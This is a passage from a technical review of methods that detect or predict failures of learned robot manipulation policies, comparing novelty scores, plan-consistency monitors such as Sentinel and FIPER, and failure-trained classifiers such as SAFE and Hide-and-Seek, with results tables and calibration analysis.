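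Later tests by other groups partly support the ranking. On the surgical robot, Huang and colleagues found that logpZO caught 61.9% of failures with the wrist camera and a version of RND caught 42.2%, and each raised false alarms on 2.5% of successes. In *RAFAIL* (2026), both scores had the highest accuracy on a real pick-and-place task, but no single setup did well on every task.

### Do failures look unfamiliar?

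Two tests by Römer and colleagues cover the four combinations of familiar or novel conditions with success or failure. In the first, a simulated policy pushed a T-shaped block onto a target, and conditions were the same in calibration and testing. In the second, a real robot moved bowls and a toy brick. The researchers added new background objects, such as fruit or a pan, but kept the thresholds set under ordinary conditions. The table shows the share of episodes in which each score raised an alarm. This version of RND used only observations, not planned movements.

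| | Successful episodes | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions (simulated block) | logpZO 13%, RND 14% | logpZO 19%, RND 15% |
| New background objects (real robot) | logpZO 51%, RND 60% | logpZO 90%, RND 98% |

In familiar conditions, a failed episode was barely more likely than a successful one to set off an alarm. With new objects, both scores caught nearly all the failures but also flagged more than half of the successes. The comparison between the two rows is rough because they come from different robots and policies, and the block-pushing policy succeeded only 20% of the time. But the top row alone is strong evidence against assuming that failures look unfamiliar.

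The alarms with new objects often came very early. When the real robot stacked bowls, logpZO caught every failure, on average after just 3% of the duration of the longest episode, but it also flagged 64% of the successes. The robot had hardly done anything that early, so the score was probably high because of the new objects rather than a coming failure. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that out-of-distribution detectors in general often flag episodes as failures soon after they start.

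Familiar failures also occurred in Xu and colleagues' simulations, where the main policy failed under ordinary conditions in 2% of can episodes, 10% of nut episodes, 15% of hammer episodes, and 23% of frame episodes. They acknowledge that a policy can fail because it happens to sample a poor movement. Such an episode looks familiar at first, and a novelty score can rise only once the mistake changes what the robot observes. In one nut episode, logpZO crossed the threshold as the nut slipped from the gripper, so it usefully detected the failure but did not predict it.

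Some failures barely change the images. In Huang and colleagues' tests with the wrist camera, logpZO caught all 40 failures in which they had added blood to the image, but only 2 of 20 in which the ring slipped and 1 of 10 in which the camera froze. A frozen camera keeps sending an image that looked normal a moment earlier. Xu and colleagues report a related limitation of their learned scores, which sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

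### Changing the episodes that set the threshold

Xu and colleagues also kept the score the same and calibrated its threshold in two ways, either only on successes from familiar conditions or on successes from the condition under test. For the crumpled towel, the second method used 17 successful episodes from the same kind of start.

In simulation, the threshold calibrated only on familiar conditions worked well even after the camera jump. On the real robots, it flagged most episodes in the changed conditions, including successful ones, while thresholds calibrated on each condition did better. Xu and colleagues observed that the real policies were more sensitive to the changes than the simulated ones were to the camera jump. The simulations also had far more calibration data, with almost 900 successes for the nut task.

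An invented example shows why recalibrating can help so much. Suppose successful episodes in familiar conditions have peak scores between 10 and 20, and a green cloth adds 30 to every score. Successes with the cloth then peak between 40 and 50, so a threshold of 20 flags all of them. If failures with the cloth peak between 60 and 80, the old threshold flags them too, even though their scores are higher than those of the successes. A new threshold of 50 separates the two groups perfectly.

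If those failures also peaked between 40 and 50, the new threshold would remove the false alarms but miss every failure. Recalibrating changes only the threshold, so it helps only if failures score higher than successes within the same condition.

The monitor also needs a way to identify which condition applies. Pooling successes from all conditions removes that need, but in the example the pooled threshold would be about 50, so the monitor would miss a failure in familiar conditions that peaked at 30. Nobody can calibrate in advance for an unforeseen change, yet handling such changes is what makes novelty detection attractive.

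The evidence from the real robots is also limited. The crumpled-towel test of the condition-specific threshold had 12 successes and 8 failures, so one missed failure changes the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points. The familiar-only threshold had a different test set of 50 episodes. Only 13 of the 17 calibration successes set the margin, which is too few for a 5% guarantee because even using the largest of the 13 amounts as the margin gives a false-alarm bound of 1 in 14, or about 7%. The improvement is plausible given how badly the familiar-only threshold did, but these tests can't measure it precisely.

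Collecting successes in a new condition also produces failures, so leaving out failure data is optional. At the towel policy's 58% success rate from the changed start, 17 successes take about 29 attempts, and the other 12 are failures. Someone has to check every outcome to find the successes, which also labels the failures. Twelve failures may be too few to train a classifier, but they are enough for a first estimate of how many failures the new threshold catches.

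### Should a slow success set off an alarm?

Xu and colleagues suggest that slow or jerky successes should perhaps count as failures, which would justify many of the false alarms in changed conditions. The suggestion has some merit, since a robot that jerks a cup upright may spill the next one, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show how close an episode came to failing.

This suggestion redefines failure after the results are in, which is a problem because the towel task had a fixed criterion for success from the start. If an alarm is a reason to relabel a success as a failure, no alarm can be false. However, the accuracies Xu and colleagues report use the original labels, so they don't depend on the suggestion.

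The alarms also have simpler explanations. The spatula and the green cloth were visible from the first image, however smoothly the robot moved. logpZO receives only two consecutive observations at a time, which reveal little about whether an episode is slow overall.

Slowness could also cause false alarms through the changing threshold. If a robot starts its second fold late, the monitor compares that fold with scores from a later stage of the calibration episodes. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter a robot's speed. Rolland and colleagues make the same criticism of FAIL-Detect, and their own monitor matches each new image to the most similar stage of the demonstrations before choosing a threshold. Huang and colleagues found little difference between the two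 kinds of threshold when they tested logpZO, which caught 61.9% of failures with a constant threshold and 65.3% with a changing one. But they didn't change the conditions for their successful test episodes, so that result is weak evidence about slow successes in an unfamiliar scene.

A fairer test of Xu and colleagues' suggestion would set limits on time and jerkiness in advance, or have people grade the successful episodes without seeing the monitor's scores. The monitor would be detecting poor execution if the successes it flagged were slower and rougher than others in the same condition, but only the green cloth if it flagged smooth and jerky successes equally often.

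### Human demonstrations and the policy's own successes

"Success-only" therefore means one thing for FAIL-Detect's score and another for its threshold, and the two kinds of success leave out different things.

A policy may succeed while behaving in ways the demonstrations don't show, such as pausing before a grasp or approaching an object from an angle that no demonstrator used. A score fitted to demonstrations will tend to rate this behavior as novel. Calibrating on the policy's successes partly corrects for this, because behavior that is common in them raises the calibration scores and therefore the threshold. But the higher threshold also makes the monitor miss any failure with a similar score.

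Rolland and colleagues fit the score to half of the demonstrations and set the threshold with the other half. A score is usually lower on the data it was fitted to, so using the same data for both steps would make the threshold too low. An engineer can set up such a monitor before the policy has ever run. However, the false-alarm bound then applies to new human demonstrations, and the policy's successes may score differently.

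The policy's own successes include few episodes from situations where it usually fails. Suppose half of all starts are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. Hard starts make up only 10% of the successes. A set of 20 successful calibration episodes would include two hard starts on average, with a 12% chance of including none. Demonstrations don't have this gap if the demonstrators can handle both kinds of start.

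The gap also means that improving the policy can make the monitor worse. If a new version also succeeded on 90% of the hard starts, half of its successes would come from hard starts, which made up only a tenth of the calibration data. If episodes from hard starts tend to score higher, the old threshold would produce more false alarms, even though the robot would fail far less often.

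## Telling harmless novelty from failure without failure data: Sentinel and FIPER

A monitor that scores only camera observations can't show whether an unfamiliar green cloth will make the robot fail. The policy's planned movements can help, because a policy that can handle a new scene tends to produce orderly plans. Sentinel and FIPER both monitor these plans and need data only from successful episodes.

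### How Sentinel compares successive plans

The policy replans before it finishes a plan, so successive plans overlap. In one simulated task, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, each plan covers 16 steps and the robot carries out 8 before replanning. The second half of the old plan therefore covers the same period as the first half of the new one. Agia and colleagues expect these halves to agree in familiar situations and to diverge when the scene develops in a way the training data didn't cover.

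At each decision, Sentinel samples a batch of plans, 256 of them for the T-shaped block, and measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one, a score called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency). It compares batches because plans are partly random. A policy facing an obstacle may go left in half of its plans and right in the other half, so two individual plans can differ widely when nothing is wrong. Sentinel adds up the distances over the episode and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful episodes in simulation or 10 on a real robot.

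The monitor uses successful episodes only to set its threshold. Failed episodes in the calibration set could therefore make it miss more failures, but they wouldn't change how episodes rank by score. So a failure can't lower its own score by being frequent, the way it does when a novelty score is fitted to all episodes.

The choice of successes for calibration still matters. Agia and colleagues removed successful episodes in which the robot jittered or damaged an object, since calibrating on them would have made such behavior count as normal. They also tried calibrating on human demonstrations, which produced many more false alarms. They attribute this to the policy's errors growing in situations that its own movements create.

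Their box-closing test shows how STAC handles harmless novelty. Two robots fold in the lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of episodes with familiar boxes and 41% with resized ones. The two novelty scores in the table compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes as a compressed form of an image. One score uses the policy's own network, and the other uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model.

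| Score | Familiar boxes: failures caught | Familiar boxes: successes without an alarm | Resized boxes: failures caught | Resized boxes: successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, policy's network | 25% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Novelty, CLIP | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| STAC | 100% | 94% | 99% | 93% |

Both novelty scores flagged every success with a resized box, while STAC flagged 7%. The novelty score from the policy's own network also missed most failures with familiar boxes, though there were few such failures. Like STAC, a score based on the policy's training error, recomputed on its new plans, did well on the box. It caught all failures with resized boxes and left 94% of successes unflagged. On the T-shaped block, however, an embedding-based novelty score did well because unusual observations happened to coincide with failure.

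### A second check for steady but wrong plans

STAC misses failures in which the policy keeps to a wrong plan. In another simulated task, two robots cover a white box with a black blanket. When the box stood outside the range of positions in the demonstrations, the policy succeeded in only 3% of episodes, often because it kept to a plan that put the blanket in the wrong place. STAC caught 12% of all failures on this task. In a second set of box-closing episodes, chosen because they produced this kind of failure, it caught 65%.

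Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The model receives a description of the task, a video of the episode so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes questions about the video, answers them, and classifies the robot as on course or failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the model reports a failure. One of the models, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but acceptable for detecting a misplaced blanket.

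The best setup for the blanket task took a majority vote over several prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It caught 85% of failures on its own and 88% together with STAC, and the combination raised false alarms on 11% of successes. GPT-4o worked best on the box task but flagged 95% of successes on the blanket task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 65% of successes on the box task. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. An engineer can still check whether a model raises too many false alarms by testing it on successful episodes alone.

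On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and flagged one of ten successes. Agia and colleagues say it is meant to detect failures as they happen, not predict them. With the resized boxes, STAC raised alarms after 14.7 seconds on average, and GPT-4o after 21.

### How FIPER combines novelty with scattered plans

FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is meant to raise alarms earlier. It combines a novelty score for observations with a measure of how widely the policy's plans scatter.

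The novelty score uses random network distillation, as one of the FAIL-Detect scores does, but applies it to the policy's embedding of the observation. This embedding is trained to help choose movements, so it tends to leave out irrelevant visual detail. A version that used raw images did much worse. Römer, Kobras and colleagues used the same successful episodes of the policy to fit the score and set the thresholds, with 50 per task in simulation and 10 on real robots.

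To measure scatter, FIPER samples 30 to 256 plans at each decision, depending on the task. For each future step, it divides the planned gripper positions into small cells and finds the share p of plans in each cell. It then computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, and sums it over all steps.

Suppose the policy samples 32 plans. At a given step, the entropy is 0 if all the positions fall into one cell, 1 if half are in a cell on the left and half in a cell on the right, and 4 if they spread evenly over 16 cells. Variance could be higher for the left-right split than for the even spread, because it depends on distance and the left and right cells may be far apart. But a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side isn't failing, whereas plans spread over 16 cells suggest it has no clear way forward.

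Entropy also avoids a weakness of STAC. Suppose a policy's plans are split between going left and going right, and then it settles on left. STAC rises because the new batch of plans differs from the old one, even though nothing is wrong, while entropy falls from 1 to 0.

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent decisions, so one odd image or a brief spread in the policy's plans is unlikely to set off an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time, because the two scores tend to cause different false alarms. Novelty is high in an unfamiliar scene even if the policy can handle it, and entropy can be high during a successful episode if the demonstrators performed that part of the task in many different ways. Sentinel accepts an alarm from either of its two checks because they are meant to catch different failures.

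### Testing familiar and novel successes and failures

Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested whether their scores respond to failure or only to novelty. On three simulated tasks, they ran the policy in familiar conditions and with changed objects or target positions. The tasks were sorting blocks by color, stacking blocks, and pushing the T-shaped block. Their success rates imply roughly these numbers of episodes:

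| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 269 | 181 |
| Novel conditions | 430 | 620 |

The failure rate was 40% even in familiar conditions, and 59% in novel ones. A useful failure score should be lower for novel successes than for familiar failures, whereas a pure novelty score would do the reverse. On average, both of FIPER's scores were clearly lower for novel successes than for familiar failures. The gap was larger for its novelty score than for logpZO, the best score in FAIL-Detect, or PCA-kmeans, which measures the distance from an embedding to the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful episodes. FIPER's other score, entropy, had a larger gap than two other scores based on plans, including STAC. But scores based on plans generally had smaller gaps than those based on observations.

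A gap between averages doesn't guarantee useful alarms. Across the study's five tasks, including two on real robots, PCA-kmeans caught 99% of failures but also raised alarms on 76% of successes. FIPER's novelty score alone had a balanced accuracy of 55% on the T-shaped block. This fits the later test in which random network distillation barely separated failures from successes on a simulated block.

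For comparison, the second column below shows the balanced accuracy a perfect novelty detector would have, calculated from the episode counts and success rates. Such a detector would flag every episode with changed conditions and no others. The other columns show measured values.

| Task | Perfect novelty detector | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 63% | 56% | 67% | 66% |
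| Stacking | 59% | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| T-shaped block | 56% | 58% | 55% | 71% |

FIPER beat the perfect novelty detector on every task, though by only three points on sorting. The best evidence that it can catch failures in familiar conditions comes from the T-shaped block task. About 90 of that task's 197 failures happened in such conditions, and FIPER caught 98% of all 197, so it missed at most a few of the 90. It also flagged 56% of the successes.

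### How much the novelty signal adds

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78% over the five tasks, compared with 69% for logpZO, 68% for STAC and 61% for PCA-kmeans. When FIPER detected a failure, its alarm came on average after 30% of the maximum episode length, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. For each method, Römer, Kobras and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that did best on the test episodes. That choice requires outcome labels, so a monitor built without failure data would probably do somewhat worse.

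Requiring both signals for an alarm, rather than either one, cut false alarms from 95% to 35% of successful episodes. The monitor still caught 91% of failures, down from 100%.

Entropy accounts for most of that improvement. Alone, it caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm on 56% of successes. These figures imply that the novelty score alone flagged roughly 86% of successes, so it seldom prevented an alarm that entropy would have raised. On the three simulated tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was at most one point higher than entropy's. Almost all the gain from adding novelty came from the two real tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing the chair, which had only 20 test episodes each. The results are much stronger evidence that scattered plans are a sign of failure than that adding novelty improves detection.

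The comparison with STAC also depends on how the test is set up. On the T-shaped block, STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90% in Agia and colleagues' test but 71% in Römer, Kobras and colleagues' test, although both used the same data. The likely reason is that the second test added up STAC scores over 15 decisions instead of the whole episode. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that adding up scores over the whole episode works best when failures last much longer than successes, because a longer episode produces a larger total. Such a total partly measures elapsed time. A later re-analysis tests this by comparing both monitors with a clock.

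FIPER's windows were long too, at 25 decisions for one score and 50 for the other. Episodes lasted at most 38 decisions with the T-shaped block and 22 with the chair, so the longer window covered the whole episode on those tasks. However, FIPER's threshold changes during the episode, so FIPER compares each sum with sums from successful episodes at the same point. This should weaken the effect of episode length.

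*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) followed FIPER's test procedure with a larger vision-language-action model on nine simulated tasks. Its score estimates the policy's uncertainty about its movements due to gaps in its training. The best version was 79% accurate, close to FIPER's average on other tasks, but its alarms came later, after 47% of the maximum episode length.

### Why the guarantee covers only false alarms

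As with other monitors calibrated only on successes, conformal prediction can bound FIPER's false alarms but not its missed failures. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals do, so if each signal wrongly flags at most 5% of new successes in familiar conditions, FIPER also wrongly flags at most 5%. Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its checks does, so its false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two checks' rates. Agia and colleagues prove a bound only for STAC.

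Requiring both signals can increase the number of missed failures. If each signal alone caught 90% of failures, requiring both would catch between 80% and 90%, depending on how many failures both signals missed. Calculating the real figure requires failed episodes.

The bound doesn't apply to the threshold behind FIPER's best results, which caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successes. That threshold limits alarms at each time step separately. If 5% of successes exceed it at each step, many more than 5% can exceed it at some point in the episode. With a changing threshold that satisfies the bound, FIPER raised no alarm in 84% of successes but caught only 72% of failures, and its alarms came after 47% of the maximum episode length instead of 30%.

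Even with that threshold, FIPER flagged 16% of successes, above the targets of 1% to 10%. Most of the successes in the test came from novel conditions, which the bound doesn't cover. Römer, Kobras and colleagues suspect that the small number of episodes, and the use of the same episodes to fit the novelty score and set the thresholds, also contributed.

### Failures that look normal

Whether a failure looks normal depends on what the monitor measures. In the blanket task, the box was in an unusual place, which a score based on camera images could have detected, but STAC stayed low because successive plans agreed. FIPER would miss a similar failure if its sampled plans also clustered tightly, because high novelty alone can't trigger its alarm.

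A robot that stops moving can cause the same problem. If every plan keeps the gripper where it is, the plans neither change over time nor differ from one another, so both STAC and entropy stay low. Some stuck robots are easier to detect. FIPER caught almost all failures on the task with the T-shaped block, even though the block sometimes came to rest partly on the target at the wrong angle.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured this problem in world action models, which predict future camera images as well as movements. Their consistency score compares compressed representations of the predicted images and the images the cameras record after the robot moves. A large mismatch lowers the score, which should be a sign of failure. On most tasks, successful episodes did score higher than failed ones.

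On some tasks, including turning on a sink faucet, the order was reversed. In many of the failed episodes on these tasks, the robot had stalled and the scene barely changed. The model could easily predict an almost motionless scene, so these episodes received high consistency scores. Ruan and colleagues call this "background collapse". It often happened when the policy stopped as if the task were complete, or when the object left the camera's view. For the two models they tested, the correlation across episodes between the amount of change in the scene and the consistency score was −0.47 and −0.35, so scenes with less movement tended to score higher.

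Consistency predicted success with an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other, but these figures include only tasks on which successes were more consistent on average than failures. An engineer needs labeled failures to identify those tasks. On the other tasks, a monitor that treated low consistency as a warning would tend to flag successes more readily than failures.

A monitor that treats a lack of movement as a warning could also flag a robot that has finished its task or is waiting for something. Ruan and colleagues instead try to prevent stalls by sampling eight possible futures and carrying out the plan whose predicted future is closest to the average. This raised the success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% for one model and from 90.2% to 93.0% for the other.

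A failure can also look unusual for a moment and then normal again. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes an episode in which a robot drops a cable while unplugging it. Once the cable is out of the camera's view, the monitor's uncertainty returns to its normal level, because the scene again shows a robot that isn't handling a cable. If the monitor doesn't raise an alarm when the cable falls, its later scores won't show that the task has failed. Failed attempts to grab the cable are rare in the training data, so they also tend to raise the uncertainty, even though the robot can still succeed afterward.

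## A robot monitor trained on labeled failures: SAFE

SAFE is a monitor for vision-language-action models, the robot policies that follow written instructions. Engineers train it on labeled successes and failures from several tasks and can then use it on tasks for which they have no recorded episodes. A monitor trained this way can learn that stalls usually end in failure, even though a monitor calibrated only on successes can classify a stalled robot as normal.

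### Why new tasks strain a success-only reference

According to *SAFE*, these policies succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training and 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. Every episode of a new task differs from the reference data, yet close to half may succeed. A novelty score that flags all of these episodes catches every failure but also interrupts every success, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

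Xu and colleagues reduced false alarms in changed conditions by recalibrating on successes from those conditions. This is practical for a robot that only folds towels. But a person can give a vision-language-action model an instruction nobody has tried, and then there are no successes to calibrate on.

### How SAFE learns from final outcomes

The monitor's input is the policy's internal features, the numbers the network's last layer computes just before it produces a movement. In a two-dimensional map of these features for one set of simulated tasks, failing episodes gathered in one region, whatever the task. When a robot dropped a pot halfway through an episode, its features moved into that region. The policy mostly failed in the same way on all of these tasks, with its planned movements becoming unstable and the arm leaving the camera's view. On a real robot, where the tasks were more diverse,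 the map showed no clear separation.

Each training episode has one label, y, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Nobody marks when the episode went wrong. One version of SAFE uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that here has two layers. It turns the features at each step into a number q between 0 and 1, and the score at step t is the running total, s_t = q_1 + … + q_t. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

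loss = Σ_i [ y_i Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y_i) Σ_t s_t ]

Here i runs over episodes and t over the steps of an episode. The highest possible score at step t is t, so a failed episode adds the gap between t and its score to the loss at every step. A successful episode adds its score at every step. Training therefore raises scores in failed episodes and lowers them in successful ones.

Suppose an episode has three steps with outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so its scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. It adds 1.6 to the loss if it succeeded and 0.9 + 1.7 + 1.8 = 4.4 if it failed. The first output is part of all three scores, while the last is part of only one. In a failed episode, the loss therefore gives the most weight to the early steps, when often nothing has gone wrong yet.

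The other version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and its loss is the standard cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ_i Σ_t [ y_i log s_t + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_t) ]

Both versions give the rarer outcome more weight so that the more common one doesn't dominate training. If successes and failures have equal total weight and there is enough data, the score that minimizes cross-entropy for a behavior x is p_f(x)/(p_f(x) + p_s(x)). This score rises with p_f(x)/p_s(x), so it ranks behaviors by their true failure rate. In the invented log of 1,000 episodes, it would put the behaviors in the correct order: 0.99 for the stall, 0.21 for the less common routine, 0.12 for the unusual grasp, and 0.06 for the usual routine.

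SAFE uses failures only to fit the score. Its threshold comes from successful episodes of the training tasks and, as in FAIL-Detect, changes during an episode. Conformal prediction bounds the false-alarm rate on new episodes of those tasks, but not on new tasks. On new tasks, the rate was close to its target on two of five benchmarks and above it on the other three.

### Results on seen and unseen tasks

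The tests covered the policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. One simulated benchmark had ten long household tasks with 50 episodes each, and three tasks were held out of training. Another had four tasks for each of two simulated robots, with 100 episodes per task and one task held out per robot. A real robot arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. Each task contributed 30 successes and 30 failures, and three randomly chosen tasks were held out.

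The table gives AUROC on episodes of equal length within each task. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the center of a group, relative to the group's spread in that direction. The neighbor distance measures how far a point lies from the most similar recorded points.

| Score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
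|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP version | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Neighbor distance (cosine) | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.539 |

Averaged across the simulation benchmarks, the MLP version was barely better than the simple distances on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, its AUROC was seven points higher than logpZO's and more than ten points higher than Mahalanobis distance's. The lead over logpZO came from two of the four combinations of policy and benchmark. With OpenVLA, the MLP version scored 0.735 and logpZO 0.529, and on the benchmark with two simulated robots they scored 0.848 and 0.747. On the other two combinations, logpZO was level or slightly ahead.

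Results on the real robot were less favorable. The MLP version again had the highest AUROC, but its score fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. *SAFE* suggests that the drop occurs because failures across such diverse tasks have too little in common.

People also marked when each failed episode went wrong, and some of SAFE's alarms came before that point. With π0-FAST in simulation, the MLP version had flagged about 40% of the failures by the end of the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the score must have depended on the scene, the instruction or the first planned movements rather than on a visible mistake.

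### The novelty baselines also used failures

In these tests, logpZO and the distance scores used both successful and failed episodes. Each score was the distance to successes minus the distance to failures. For logpZO, this meant fitting one model to successful episodes and another to failed ones, then subtracting the second model's score from the first's.

An invented example shows how much the subtraction changes. The distances are in arbitrary units.

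| Episode | Distance to successes | Distance to failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Familiar failure | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Any episode of a new task | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A success-only score would use the first distance alone and rank the new task as the most suspect. Subtracting the second distance ranks it below the familiar failure, because a new task is far from both groups. The subtraction cancels much of the effect of novelty, so the score depends more on which outcome the episode resembles.

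SAFE's table therefore compares ways of using labels. It shows that a small trained network often carries over to new tasks better than a difference of distances does, but it doesn't measure how much the labels help. *SAFE* reports no version of these scores fitted to successes alone, in the main results or the appendix. Measuring the labels' benefit would require fitting the same score with and without the failures and testing both versions on the same episodes.

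Success-only scores on similar features have had mixed results. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* fitted two of them to five successful episodes per task, then moved the objects to new positions. Across three groups of tasks, random network distillation had AUROCs of 0.815, 0.604 and 0.859. Distance to the nearest cluster of successes had AUROCs of 0.782, 0.369 and 0.648, so in the second group it usually ranked successes as more suspect than failures. The policy and the changes differed from SAFE's, so comparing these figures with SAFE's can't show how much labels help. A success-only monitor can still transfer to new tasks, as the progress monitor from Bhardwaj and colleagues did in simulation.

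### Finding the moment of failure from episode labels

SAFE applies an episode's label to every step, so the steps before anything went wrong also count as failure. Hide-and-Seek, the monitor from Park and colleagues, uses the same labels but assumes only that a failed episode contains at least one step that should score higher than every step of a successful episode. For each pair of a failed and a successful episode, the main part of its loss is

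max(0, m − highest score in the failed episode + highest score in the successful episode)

where m is a margin. With m = 1 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7. Training raises the peak in the failed episode and lowers the peak in the successful one. A good grasp early in a failed episode can keep a low score because this part of the loss depends only on the peaks.

Another part of the loss treats the step where a failed episode's score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. Park and colleagues switch this part on only after 50 passes through the training data, because the sharpest rise means little until the scores have begun to separate failed episodes from successful ones.

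To check these estimated starting points, they had the language model GPT-5.2 mark the start of failure in recorded videos. Four researchers judged a sample of the marks and agreed in 90.7% of their ratings. With OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came on average 41.7% of the way through the episode and the marked start at 40.1%, while with π0 the figures were 47.0% and 47.8%. Training with the marked starts instead of the estimated ones left balanced accuracy on unseen tasks almost unchanged for OpenVLA and raised it from 89% to 92% for π0.

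Hide-and-Seek's alarms also came close to the marked start of the failure. On unseen tasks, they came before it by an average of 1.9% of the episode's length with OpenVLA and 5.2% with π0. Alarms from SAFE's MLP version came after it by an average of 27% with OpenVLA and 5% with π0. Park and colleagues attribute the delay to SAFE's running total, which takes time to build up. The averages include only failures that a monitor caught, and early alarms can cancel out late ones, so the averages don't show that most alarms left time to intervene.

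The next table gives balanced accuracy on unseen tasks. Park and colleagues followed SAFE's method for the novelty baselines, so logpZO and Mahalanobis distance again used both successes and failures.

| Unseen tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, MLP version | logpZO | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 83.4% | 77.5% | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| π0, simulation | 89.2% | 80.1% | 68.1% | 63.4% |
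| π0.5, simulation | 71.3% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 91.4% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 97.2% | 87.8% | 83.7% | 63.0% |

Hide-and-Seek did best in every row, though with π0.5 in simulation a neighbor distance scored 70.4%, within a point of it. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues trained the same network with each episode's label applied to all its steps, and balanced accuracy dropped by about 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0. Since the episodes and labels were identical, the drop came entirely from how the training used them.

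The real-robot results probably overstate how well SAFE works on new tasks in general. Each group had only four tasks, including the held-out one, and they were very similar. Two of the cube tasks, for example, differed only in whether the robot had to put a yellow or a green cube into the container.

### Training on the steps before a failure

Hide-and-Seek estimates when a failure starts. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) label that time directly and train only on the part of a failed episode before it. They argue that later steps train a monitor to recognize attempts that have already failed, for example from an object lying on the floor, rather than attempts that are about to fail.

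This method needs more labeling than SAFE does. The language model Gemini labeled each video with the time and type of the failure, at a cost of about one cent per failed episode. The monitor is an LSTM that takes features from the middle of the policy's network. It outputs a failure score and predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp. On one simulated benchmark, training on other parts of the failed episodes made early detection worse.

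Labeled failures also make it possible to calibrate the monitor against missed failures. An engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum share β of failures that the monitor must catch before they happen. The procedure looks for thresholds that satisfy both limits with 90% confidence, and returns none if the calibration data can't support them. At false-alarm limits of 15 to 50%, it returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. In every run that did return one, both limits held on new episodes of the training tasks.

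With both limits and the failure rate r, an engineer can work out how far to trust an alarm. The probability that an alarm comes from an episode that fails is at least

rβ / (rβ + (1 − r)α)

If 30% of episodes fail, a monitor that catches at least 60% of failures early and flags at most 20% of successes will be correct in at least 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or 56%, of its alarms. An engineer who calibrates only on successes can't calculate this minimum, because they don't have a lower bound on the share of failures the monitor catches early.

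Neither limit is guaranteed to hold on unseen tasks. Among the runs that returned a threshold, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86%, depending on the limit's value, and the early-detection limit held in 57 to 90%. These percentages are rough because there were few runs.

### Do classifiers learn only the failures they were shown?

The main objection to labeled references is that the collected failures may not cover those that occur in new conditions. Held-out tasks test this only partly, because a robot can fail in similar ways on different tasks, such as dropping a cup or a pot. SAFE's good results in simulation may partly reflect failures shared across tasks, like the unstable movements of π0-FAST.

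Podolinsky and colleagues tested increasingly unfamiliar tasks by holding out individual tasks, then new combinations of familiar elements, and then whole skills, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. Their measure is the share of failures caught before they happen, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that flagged successes and failures equally often would score at most 20%.

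| Held out | Their monitor, seen | Their monitor, unseen | SAFE LSTM, seen | SAFE LSTM, unseen | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 64.6% | 40.4% | 69.6% | 30.6% |
| Combinations | 67.0% | 47.0% | 64.7% | 41.2% | 64.4% | 22.3% |
| Skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 71.2% | 15.9% |

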